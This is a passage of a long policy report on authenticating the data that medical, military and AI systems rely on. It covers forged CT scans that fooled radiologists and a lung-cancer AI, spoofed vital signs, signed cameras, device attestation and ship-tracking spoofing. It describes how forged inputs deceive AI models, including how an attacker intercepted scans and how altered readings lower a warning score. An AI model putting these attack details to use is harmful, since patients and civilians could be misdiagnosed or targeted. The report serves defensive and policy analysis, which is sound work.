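In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained two AI image generators on a public collection of 888 lung scans. One learned to draw large nodules, growths that may be cancer, and the other to draw tissue without them. The software redraws only a small cube of the scan and fits it to the surrounding anatomy. The fitting matters because when the team pasted real tumours into 10 scans without it, a radiologist recognised all 10 as fake. The radiologist also wrongly called three of 10 genuine scans fake.

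Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. An AI program that had won a $1 million competition for lung cancer screening also diagnosed the scans.

| Scans | Wrong diagnoses, three radiologists | Wrong diagnoses, AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
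| 10 genuine, with cancer | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 genuine, without cancer | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

These counts come from the paper's per-patient results. Elsewhere, Mirsky and colleagues give the success rate for removals as 94% or 95.8%, rather than 90%. They also write that the attack fooled the AI completely, although the AI still found cancer in four of the 30 patients. The radiologists judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

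The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Cancers added by the software still fooled them 60% or 70% of the time (the paper gives both figures). The radiologists recognised only two of 30 places where the software had removed a nodule, and suspected a removal in five of 23 places it had not altered.

The study had few radiologists, none very senior, and 70 of its 100 scans were forgeries. In practice, a doctor can often compare a scan with earlier ones and will usually order a biopsy before major surgery. These checks would catch many false tumours but do little for a patient whose real tumour has been erased from the scan, because doctors don't usually biopsy tissue that looks healthy. No confirmed attack of this kind on a real patient appears to be public.

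With a hospital's permission, the team took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between a CT scanner and the network, then intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The scanner sent the images twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have encrypted them but did not. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

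### Newer forgeries and the software that looks for them

The 2019 software needed separate training for each kind of change. General image editors can now add or remove lesions in a real scan from a written instruction, according to *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a collection of such edits, covering 19 conditions, built to train and test detectors.

Detectors have improved too. The detector in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) outperformed human experts on images from 12 generators and six types of scan. *CTForensics* (2026) uses 75,990 images from ten generators to test whether detectors can identify images from generators they were not trained on, as a hospital would need them to. *HexMIL* (2026) applies detection to whole CT volumes instead of single slices.

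When fake scans are rare, even a very good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 scans a year and its detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms a year, and perhaps never a true one. A digital signature allows a simpler check of whether a scan has changed since the scanner made it.

### Signatures in the DICOM standard

DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, has offered digital signatures since 2001, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020). The signature and the signer's certificate are stored in the file's header, so they travel with the image. A scanner can sign an image when it creates it, and a technician or doctor can sign when they approve it. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) explains that the approval signature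 shows whether the pixels have changed since that person saw them.

The signatures add little to a scan's size or processing time. A large CT scan has 600 slices of 512 × 512 points, or about 315 megabytes at two bytes per point. A common 256-byte signature on every slice adds 0.05%, and the smallest quantum-resistant ML-DSA signature adds 0.5%. An ordinary processor can hash the whole scan in a second or two.

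If a scan's signature covers only the pixels, someone can attach one patient's genuine scan to another patient's name. If it covers the whole file, the signature stops matching when the hospital removes the name to share the scan with an AI developer. DICOM allows several signatures on one image, so a scanner could sign the whole file and separately sign only the pixels and slice numbers. The hospital could then remove the name, and the developer could still check the second signature.

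The current standard still permits the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. Altering a scan that a scanner has already signed, without changing its hash, is much harder than producing such a pair, but a buyer should still insist on SHA-256.

### Why scanners rarely sign

Nobody appears to have counted how many hospitals use these signatures. Mirsky and colleagues had never seen one in use, though they found that some suppliers offered them. Eichelberg and colleagues write that most scanners do not support them. The radiologist Benoit Desjardins, in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, blames manufacturers for not building in most of the standard's security features. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* also treats signatures and their key infrastructure as things hospitals have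 yet to deploy. None of these sources is a survey, and the observations from 2019 and 2020 may be out of date.

*Why Secure DICOM Is Poorly Accepted*, by MedCrypt, a company that sells security to device makers, cites the fear that secure connections will slow emergency care and force staff to change how they work. For signatures, a second or two per scan is hardly a serious delay. The bigger obstacle is probably that signatures are of little use unless the scanner adds them and the radiologist's viewer checks them, so no one has much reason to go first.

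Signatures can also expire before the scans they protect, since certificates typically last a few years and hospitals may keep scans for decades. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that signing a large archive again every few years isn't practical. A trusted outside body can instead sign each scan's hash together with the date, though these timestamps eventually expire too. The hospital could also publish the hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties copy so that no one can change it unnoticed.

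An attacker can delete the signature, which raises no suspicion where unsigned scans are normal. Watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the pixels, are harder to remove, but they degrade the image and have no common standard. An AI model trained on a mix of marked and unmarked scans may also learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. A simpler answer is for the archive to keep a list of scanners that always sign, as the WMO could for weather centres.

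Old scanners could use a gateway, a small computer that signs each image on its way to the archive. The gateway belongs inside the scanner's locked cabinet. The device in the 2019 test sat on the cable between the scanner and the archive, so a gateway placed after it would have signed the forged scan.

### Bedside monitors and wearables

Bedside hospital monitors send heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen readings to a nurses' station, and increasingly to software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Researchers at the security company McAfee showed in 2018 that someone on the same network could send a nurses' station false vital signs that appeared to come from one older model of monitor. In January 2025 US authorities warned that the Contec CMS8000 monitor contained a back door that could let an outsider alter how it worked, though they knew of no injuries.

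Small changes to vital signs can alter a patient's care. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which adds points for each abnormal vital sign. A patient who is alert and breathing ordinary air, with 22 breaths a minute, 93% oxygen saturation, a systolic blood pressure of 105, a pulse of 95 and a temperature of 38.2 °C, scores 7 and needs an emergency assessment. If someone changes the breaths to 20 and the oxygen to 96%, the score falls to 3 and the patient gets a routine check within hours. Both false values are normal, so a range check would accept them.

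AI models that predict deterioration use many of the same readings and are not a dependable second check. Researchers at Virginia Tech reported in 2025 that models for predicting deaths in hospital failed to recognise about 66% of the injuries in the tests.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends that devices verify the source of incoming data and send data that receivers can verify. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) singles out the link between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump, where a forged reading directly changes a dose. It warns against relying on checksums and against deriving keys from serial numbers, which patients may disclose. It also recommends designs in which breaking into one device does not reveal the keys of others. The guidance notes that authentication does not show that data are valid, although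 another passage treats authenticity as implying accuracy.

A signature on a wearable sensor's data identifies the device but often doesn't establish who was wearing it. A participant in a drug trial, for example, could lend an activity tracker to a fitter friend. The FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) recommends recording the device as the source of its data and telling participants not to let anyone else wear it.

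### Provenance in FHIR

Once a reading enters a patient's record, hospitals often exchange it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used health data standard. FHIR's Provenance records identify a piece of data and list who or what acted on it, when, and what sources they used. For a temperature of 38.2 °C, these records could trace the reading from the thermometer, through the ward's monitoring software, to the nurse who confirmed it.

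A Provenance record can include a digital signature, but the standard does not require one. Without a signature, anybody who can write to the server can also write a false history. US certification rules for health-record software require it to exchange at least a time stamp and the author's organisation, which identify the hospital but not the thermometer that took a reading. Servers are also allowed to store the same content in a different layout, so the signer and verifier must agree on one form of the text, as they would for weather notifications.

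### Audit trails and Part 11

The best-known rules for audit trails are in Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Part 11 dates from 1997 and covers electronic records that companies must keep for the FDA or send to it, such as drug trial results.

The rule in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it. Where appropriate, the system must also check whether the device entering data is a valid source, which is the closest the rule comes to requiring instrument authentication.

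The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that the audit trail show who made each change and in what role, the old and new values and, where relevant, the reason. The trail need not record every keystroke. Nobody should be able to edit it or switch it off, and only authorised administrators should be able to change the system's clock.

Since 2003 the FDA has chosen not to strictly enforce some of Part 11's audit-trail requirements, and it lets companies base their approach on a documented risk assessment. It also doesn't assess hospital record systems against Part 11. The requirements apply once data reach the trial sponsor's own system, so they wouldn't cover a change someone made to a scan in the hospital a day earlier. For wearables, inspectors look at the central database, not the device.

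### How a log exposes later edits

Part 11 does not specify how to stop a database administrator from changing both a record and its audit trail. An append-only log makes such a change detectable by storing, with each entry, a hash of that entry and the previous hash.

| Entry | Hash stored with it |
|---|---|
| 1. 09:00, monitor 7, temperature 38.2 °C | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2. 09:10, nurse gives paracetamol | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2) |
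| 3. 09:40, monitor 7, temperature 37.6 °C | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3) |

If someone later changes 38.2 to 37.2 in entry 1, the entry will no longer match h₁, and anyone who recomputes the chain will see the mismatch. Replacing h₁ makes h₂ wrong, and so on to the end of the chain.

An administrator can still recompute every hash and produce a consistent false log. The hospital therefore has to send the latest hash to someone outside, such as another hospital or a timestamping service. Once an outsider holds h₃, changing any of the first three entries produces a hash that doesn't match it. If the hospital sends a hash every hour, a forger has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. Staff record a genuine correction as a new entry, which leaves the old value in place, as Part 11 requires.

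Long logs usually store their hashes in a tree rather than a chain. To check one entry among a million, an auditor needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and doesn't have to see other patients' data.

A log or signature can't show whether a reading was already false when it was logged or signed. In the 2019 attack, the archive's log would have correctly recorded when the scan arrived from the CT scanner, and any hash it stored would have matched the scan with the false tumour. The log would have exposed the forgery only if the scanner had hashed the image before sending it.

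### American rules for devices and hospitals

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*) took effect in March 2023. It applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Manufacturers must have a plan for handling vulnerabilities, provide security updates and list each device's software components. They must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.

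The law doesn't mention authenticating measurements, but the FDA's recommendations do. They are not binding, but they have some force because the agency decides what reaches the market. For example, the FDA says it would probably reject nursing-station alarm software that lacked the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat if the manufacturer could not supply adequate data. DLA Piper (2026) describes the February 2026 revision of the guidance as a minor update to align it with new quality rules.

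Section 524B applies when a manufacturer submits a device for authorisation. A scanner that the FDA cleared in 2015 can keep sending unsigned images until its manufacturer makes a change that requires a new submission.

US hospitals must follow the security rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The current rule lists a mechanism for confirming that nobody has improperly altered health data, but classes it as "addressable", so a hospital can do something else if it documents why. On 6 January 2025 the health department published a proposed update that would remove most of that flexibility and require encryption and multi-factor login, with exceptions for some older medical devices.

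The department estimated the cost at about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion in total. The first-year cost is about 0.2% of US health spending, but small clinics would have to find money for systems they may not have the staff to run. The department received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In December 2025 more than 100 health care organisations asked it to withdraw the proposal, citing the burden and the government's own deregulation policy (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

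The proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule are still pending, but the projected date for final action has moved from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The government now lists the rule under "long-term actions", though Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) interprets the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish it.

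### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art in information security and to tell hospitals the minimum security needed to run the device. It does not require digital signatures on images or readings. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, excludes devices covered by this regulation. The EU AI Act treats much of the AI in them as high-risk.

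The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will require health-record systems to include a standard logging component that records who opened which kinds of data and when. The main requirements apply to patient summaries and prescriptions from March 2029, and to medical images and laboratory results from March 2031. An access log helps investigators find out who could have altered a scan, but it doesn't show whether the image changed before it reached the record.

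### Paying for old equipment

Hospitals keep scanners for ten years or more, and Mirsky and colleagues found that the scanners rarely receive software updates. Some image archives could not encrypt their traffic. There are few public figures on the cost of adding signatures. Assuming, for illustration, that each old scanner needs a signing gateway that costs $5,000 to buy, install and test, a hospital with 20 such scanners would pay $100,000. A single new CT scanner can cost several times that. The hospital would also have to update its viewers and pay someone to manage the keys.

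Readings from bedside monitors are harder to authenticate, because a large hospital has hundreds of monitors and a gateway for each would be expensive. Hospitals can put old monitors on a separate network that few other machines can reach. Fewer people can then send false readings, but the readings remain unsigned.

Closing the archive to the internet costs much less and should come first. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers exposed to the internet in 2019. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports that 44% of the exposed servers it studied fall into groups running identical software, so one flaw can give attackers access to many of them.

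### When a signature check fails

Most failed checks will have harmless causes. Suppose one check in 1,000 fails because of an expired certificate or a wrong clock. A hospital with 100,000 scans a year would see about two failures a week on average, but they would be unevenly spread, because one expired certificate could affect every scan from a machine until someone renewed it. If the viewer refused to open those images, a stroke patient might wait for treatment because of an administrative mistake.

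Desjardins wants viewers to show a warning when a signature is missing or fails, which is safer than blocking the image. But staff who see a needless warning twice a week will learn to click past it. Viewers should therefore distinguish an expired certificate, which leaves the scan no less trustworthy than an unsigned one, from an image that no longer matches its signature even though the certificate is valid. In the second case, the technician can compare the image with the copy on the scanner's disk. Scanning the patient again is a last resort because it means another dose of radiation.

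The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how a device should respond to failed authentication, and the safe response varies by device. An insulin pump can ignore a glucose reading that fails the check and return to a preset dose, as it would if the sensor lost contact. A nurses' station should not discard a failed reading that shows a patient's heart stopping, because a missed alarm may be fatal, while a false one only sends a nurse to the bedside. It could let unauthenticated readings raise an alarm but not cancel one. Someone could still wear the nurses out with false alarms, although the first bedside visit would show that the patient was well.

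## Defence imagery, signed cameras and device attestation

Besides their own equipment, armed forces rely on images and position reports from allied aircraft, commercial satellites, captured phones and strangers' social media posts. A defence ministry can put signing keys in its own drones and negotiate signatures with allies and satellite companies, but it can't control whether a bystander's video is signed.

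AI models process much of this material before an analyst sees it. Some search images for vehicles or ships, and others fuse feeds, for instance by matching a radar echo, a position report and a shape in a photograph to the same ship. The US military and NATO both use the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that does both. Fusion can expose a false report when other sensors contradict it, but it can also hide a weak source, because the analyst sees a symbol on a map that may rest on one unverified video.

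An enemy can gain by adding a false target as well as by hiding a real one, since a false target may draw a missile or lead to a strike on civilians.

### How a camera signs a photograph

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the main open standard for signed media. It calls its signed records Content Credentials. The Leica M11-P became the first consumer camera to produce them in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes what happens when someone takes a picture:

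1. The camera writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the photograph, such as the camera model and the fact that the camera created the image. One assertion must contain a hash of the image.
2. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
3. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds this in the picture file.
4. A program called a validator later recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list.

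Suppose an analyst crops a signed drone photograph to show one vehicle. The crop no longer matches the original hash, so the editing software checks the original manifest, records the result, names the original as the "parent" and signs a new manifest with its own key. A reader can follow the whole history but can check only the last manifest against the cropped image. Unless someone kept the original, the reader has to rely on the editing software's record of the earlier steps.

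If someone edits the file without recording the edit, a later signer can add a new manifest, and C2PA (2025) suggests that readers can then trust the file based on their trust in that signer. This makes sense when the signer is a newspaper with a reputation to protect, but it is less useful to an analyst who wants to know what the sensor recorded.

C2PA also states that Content Credentials do not establish whether the recorded provenance is true. A valid result means the record is well formed and unaltered, and the signer's certificate comes from a trusted issuer. A camera will sign a genuine photograph of an inflatable decoy tank, which is the military equivalent of the heated thermometer.

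Credentials are voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. Unsigned pictures are therefore normal on social media, and a missing signature is not evidence of forgery.

### The Nikon that signed an AI image

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had found a flaw in it. The camera's multiple exposure mode can combine a new shot with an image already on the memory card. Horshack supplied an image from a second Z6 III that had no signing certificate, and the certified camera signed the result. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that Horshack later got a Z6 III to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture of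 a pug flying an airliner.

The error occurred before signing, when the camera's software treated an imported image as its own capture. Horshack did not steal a key or break any cryptography. The certificate was genuine, the hash matched, and nobody had altered the file since the camera signed it.

Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. It warned that the credentials on users' images, including those of honest photographers, were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing images until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service.

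Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for revocation, and the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, the images failed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025. In the paper's test several months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature on a forged Nikon image as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid, and neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked.

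C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because asking a certificate authority about a certificate reveals that someone is examining an image signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids them. Such lists would be especially useful to an army because they work on networks with no internet connection and don't reveal which images its analysts are studying.

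### False locations and replaced dates

Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. The phone leaves the location out of the signed part of the file so that people can remove it for privacy. In a military image the location may matter more than the pixels, because a genuine photograph of a missile launcher with a location 50 kilometres off could send an aircraft to the wrong village.

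The researchers could also replace an image's trusted timestamp without detection, because the signed data contains no reference to it. An attacker could presumably make an old picture look recent by obtaining a new timestamp for it.

C2PA runs a programme that certifies products at two levels of assurance. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that the level appears in the signing certificate, so a ministry could accept only the higher one. But the Pixel 10's camera app has the higher level, and its location data could still be altered. C2PA says the programme allows third-party testing, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on applicants' own reports and doesn't involve examining how a product works or its source code.

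They conclude that C2PA is not ready for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 in April fixed none of the remaining problems. Version 2.3 also extended credentials to live video, according to C2PA, which makes the standard more relevant to drones.

A ministry could avoid several of these faults by running its own validators, which would use its own trust list and always check for revocation, and by including the location in the signed data. It would still need to know whether the camera had signed what its sensor recorded.

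### The cable behind the sensor

In most phones and cameras, the image sensor sends raw pixels to the main processor over an unauthenticated internal link. Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, points out that commercially available adapters can feed outside video into this link, so a camera with sound software would sign a fabricated scene. Jang also notes that the security company ElcomSoft had extracted signing keys from the software of Canon and Nikon cameras, breaking the manufacturers' earlier authentication systems.

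Jang proposes that the sensor and processor authenticate each other, and that the sensor add a message authentication code (MAC) and a running number to its data. A protected area of the processor, isolated from the operating system, would then check the data, process the image and sign it. The car industry already has a standard for securing the sensor link, because driver-assistance systems need authentic camera data.

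A 16-byte tag on each of 30 frames a second would add only 480 bytes a second to raw high-definition video, which takes up roughly 78 million bytes a second. However, the sensor needs its own key and circuitry, which a software update cannot provide. A protected camera pointed at a good screen would still sign the picture on the screen, despite Jang's claim that the design guarantees provenance.

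### How a device reports the software it runs

Attestation addresses device faults that a signature on the data cannot reveal. It gives a ground station evidence of which software a drone is running before the station accepts the drone's images.

The evidence consists mainly of hashes. As the drone starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, from the read-only code up to the camera software. Many devices have a security chip that combines the results in one running value:

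new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

The chip's record of start-up software works much like a hospital's append-only log. If an attacker installs an altered start-up program, the read-only code records the program's hash before the program runs. The altered program can then submit false hashes for everything that follows, but to reach the final value of an unaltered drone, it would need an input that SHA-256 turns into one particular output. Finding one would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. The chip signs the final value with a key that software cannot extract.

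In the architecture of Birkholz and colleagues, other parties supply what the verifier needs to interpret this evidence. The manufacturer usually acts as the endorser, vouching that the device measures and signs correctly. It often also provides the reference values, which are the expected hashes of approved software. The verifier's owner sets the policy, and the verifier applies it:

1. It checks that the evidence carries a signature from an endorsed device.
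2. It checks that the evidence is fresh. Usually it has sent the device a random number, which the device must include in what it signs, so a recording of last week's evidence fails.
3. It compares the measurements with the reference values. The policy might demand the newest software or accept any of several versions.
4. It signs a result and sends it to the relying party.

The relying party, here the ground station, then applies its own policy. It might show images from a drone with outdated software on a map but keep them out of the targeting system. Without an acceptable attestation result, it should not trust the drone.

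A drone that will be out of radio contact can collect its attestation result before take-off and show it to any ground station it meets. That result describes the drone's software at take-off, so it would not reveal an attack in flight. The drone can instead send its evidence to the ground station, which forwards it to the verifier. This gives a more recent result but requires a working link to the verifier. For a large fleet, one distributor could regularly broadcast a marker that every drone includes in its evidence to show that it is recent, so the drones would not need trustworthy clocks.

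A drone contains several computers, including a camera, a navigation receiver and a flight computer. Birkholz and colleagues describe an arrangement for such devices in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead component sends it all to the verifier.

Armies should be wary of relying only on the manufacturer's confirmation that a drone is genuine, because the enemy may have bought or captured the same model. The verifier also needs a list of the army's own drones, and someone has to remove lost drones from it promptly. Attestation evidence needs encryption too, because an eavesdropper could otherwise learn which drones run software with known flaws.

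### Would attestation have caught the Nikon fault?

Device attestation would almost certainly not have caught Horshack's forgery at the time. The camera was genuine and apparently ran Nikon's official software. Because the fault was in that approved software, the camera's measurements would still have matched the reference values.

C2PA has proposed two ways of adding attestation to signed media. In explicit attestation, the security chip signs the image's claim together with measurements of the software. In implicit attestation, only approved software on an approved device can use the signing key, so a valid signature is evidence that both were used. C2PA gives the example of a trusted camera app whose attestation implicitly proves that an image came from the sensor. The Nikon case shows that this inference fails when the approved software also accepts images from elsewhere.

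Google's Pixel 10 uses the implicit method. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that Google issues a certificate only after the phone proves that it is genuine, that the request comes from a registered app and that the key was created inside the security chip. The phone must also prove how recently it received security patches. Each key signs a single photograph, so nobody can link two pictures by their keys. The phone also has a protected clock that can timestamp pictures offline, as long as the phone stays switched on. These are strong protections against stolen keys and replaced software, but they would not by themselves have exposed a mistake like Nikon's.

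Attestation would have been useful after the fault was discovered, because Nikon could have removed the affected version from its list of approved software. If cameras had needed a new attestation result every day, those whose owners avoided Nikon's online service would have lost their approval within a day instead of continuing to sign.

| What went wrong | Signature on the image | Start-up attestation |
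|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the pixels after signing | Invalid | Normal |
| Someone replaced the camera's software | Valid, if the new software can use the key | Reveals the change |
| Approved software signed an imported image, as with Nikon | Valid | Normal until the maker withdraws that version |
| Someone fed false video into the sensor link | Valid | Normal, unless the processor also authenticates the sensor |
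| The camera photographed an inflatable tank | Valid | Normal |

### NATO's labels

NATO has standards for attaching information to data so that it stays attached when allies exchange the data. STANAG 4774 defines a confidentiality label, which specifies how secret a file is and who may see it. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind a label or other metadata to the file. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), the catalogue entry for STANAG 4778, describes the standard's purpose as a consistent way to categorise bindings "of various types and strengths". A binding can therefore be a simple association or a cryptographic one. Only a cryptographic binding would reveal that someone had moved a "NATO Secret" label to another file or replaced it with "Unclassified".

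According to NATO, a third standard, STANAG 5636, covers descriptive metadata that helps people find data. The labelling and binding standards also appear in NATO's technical profile for networks that allies share on missions. Isode (2023), which sells labelling software and so has an interest in the outcome, says that NATO is moving to make the labels mandatory and describes compatibility tests between suppliers in 2025. NATO's public catalogue does not show how many systems in the field use cryptographic binding.

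NATO designed the confidentiality label to control access, so it doesn't identify the sensor that took an image. But the binding standard also works with other metadata, so an ally could use it to attach a record of the image's origin. The signature would show which ally attached the record, but the recipient would still have to trust that ally's account of the sensor.

### American guidance and defence acts

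The US Defense Department's 2020 data strategy set the goal of keeping lineage and pedigree information bound to data throughout their life. Intelligence analysts also have to cite their sources in reports and describe the sources' quality. These rules help a reader judge a report but do not require the original sensor to sign anything. The joint guidance on AI data security from the NSA and its partners recommends signatures, but it is advisory.

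NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with the agency's Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, discusses the C2PA standard for media and favours a more durable version. That version adds an invisible watermark and a fingerprint of the content, so users can recover a picture's credentials after a website strips them. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that the agencies accept that legitimate signers can still sign misleading statements. Fifteen months after the guidance appeared, researchers including one from NSA found that C2PA fell short of its own security goals.

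Congress has dealt with provenance mainly as a problem of public communication. The defence act for fiscal year 2024, which became law in December 2023, set up a pilot programme to assess open industry standards for content provenance, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the act also ordered provenance training for the Department of Defense's public affairs and audiovisual specialists. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2024 asked for briefings on the pilot and the training. The programme could help journalists recognise a fake Pentagon photograph, but it does not help analysts who receive fake images from the field.

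The defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems and a security framework for the companies that supply them. The framework must cover risks such as poisoned data, but the act does not prescribe how sensors should authenticate their output. The EU AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it offers no substitute.

### Ships and aircraft in the wrong place

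Ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). International rules require it on most large merchant ships, mainly to prevent collisions. Aircraft do the same through ADS-B. Both use error-detecting codes but no authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast a false ship or aircraft. Armed forces and AI models that detect unusual movements use both feeds because they are cheap and cover much of the world.

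In June 2021, public tracking sites showed the British warship HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but webcams showed both ships still in port. Five days later, HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. Bjorn Bergman, who analyses ship-tracking data, found false tracks for about 100 warships from several countries, starting in August 2020. The false position messages appeared in data from shore receivers but not from satellites, so someone may have uploaded them to a tracking network without transmitting any radio signal.

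False aircraft positions more often come from real aircraft that have computed their position wrongly. ADS-B broadcasts the position that the aircraft computes from satellite navigation, so the jamming and spoofing that misplaced weather balloons in the eastern Mediterranean also made airliners appear to be at Beirut airport. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 by August. Signatures on these broadcasts would still have been valid, because each aircraft sent the position it had computed.

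Signatures would stop false ships and false identities, but they don't fit easily into the messages. An AIS position report has 168 bits, and an Ed25519 signature has 512. An ADS-B message has room for 56 bits of content, so one signature would need ten more messages. Galileo's method of publishing keys after use would suit AIS better. A 40-bit tag and a 128-bit key together take up 168 bits, the size of one position report, so sending them once every ten reports would raise traffic by about 10%. The larger obstacle is that the world's shipping companies would have to replace or update their equipment, and each country would have to certify keys for its own ships.

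Receivers can check a broadcast position without any change to the ship or aircraft. Several receivers with accurate clocks can locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. Analysts can also compare AIS tracks with satellite radar images, which show large ships whatever they broadcast. They can spot a false track if a satellite passed over at the right time and its image shows no ship at the reported position.

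### Costs in the field

Signing adds little to the data a drone sends. One quantum-resistant ML-DSA signature a second adds about 1% to compressed video sent at 2 megabits (250,000 bytes) a second. A secure chip would also raise the drone's price only slightly, by 2% if we assume it adds $10 to a $500 drone.

Managing keys near a front line is harder. Soldiers often lose small drones, and the enemy recovers some of them. A ground station could load a new key before each flight, as Vaisala does with its balloons, so that a wreck would contain only an expired key. Every other unit that checks the images would then have to learn of the new key, and a unit keeping radio silence may miss notices of new and revoked keys. If its list of revoked keys is three days old, it may still accept images that the enemy has signed with a captured key revoked since then.

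Expensive aircraft and satellites stay in service for decades, and changing their software can require long safety tests. In late 2008, US forces in Iraq found video from Predator drones on a captured militant's laptop. The downlink was unencrypted, so militants could record it with $26 software. That was a failure of secrecy, but a receiver that accepts an unprotected signal may also accept a forged one. A signing box at the ground station would protect the data only after it had crossed the radio link.

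Provenance records can also reveal how an image was taken. A record with the exact time, position and sensor would help an enemy reconstruct flight paths and avoid them. Removing the record does not always hide this information. After President Trump published a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site in August 2019, amateur satellite watchers worked out from its shadows and angles which American spy satellite had taken it.

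An intelligence agency will often remove the sensor's details from an image and add its own signature before giving the image to an ally. The ally can check that the agency released the image but not which sensor produced it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement cryptographically without revealing the facts behind it, could show that an approved sensor took the picture without identifying the sensor. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, describes such proofs as too demanding for battery-powered cameras that must respond in milliseconds. A ground station or headquarters with more computing power could perhaps create the proofs later from an image the sensor had already signed.

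Public sources do not show how many military sensors sign their images, or whether systems such as Maven reject unsigned ones. The published standard for the metadata in Western drone video, MISB ST 0601, includes a 16-bit checksum, which detects accidental errors but not forgery. Classified systems may add much stronger protection. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of forged sensor data misleading a military AI system into choosing a target. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that this has never happened, because a deceived army would have good reason to keep it secret.

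## The EU AI Act and other general rules on AI data

Power companies, hospitals and armies each have their own rules for measurements, and those rules rarely require anyone to authenticate a live reading. General rules on AI could have filled this gap for every sector, but neither the AI law the European Union adopted in 2024 nor the joint guidance on AI data that security agencies in four countries issued in 2025 makes it compulsory to check where an AI system's live measurements come from. The EU law that comes closest sets security requirements for digital products, including sensors, and doesn't regulate AI as such.

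### Which AI systems count as high-risk

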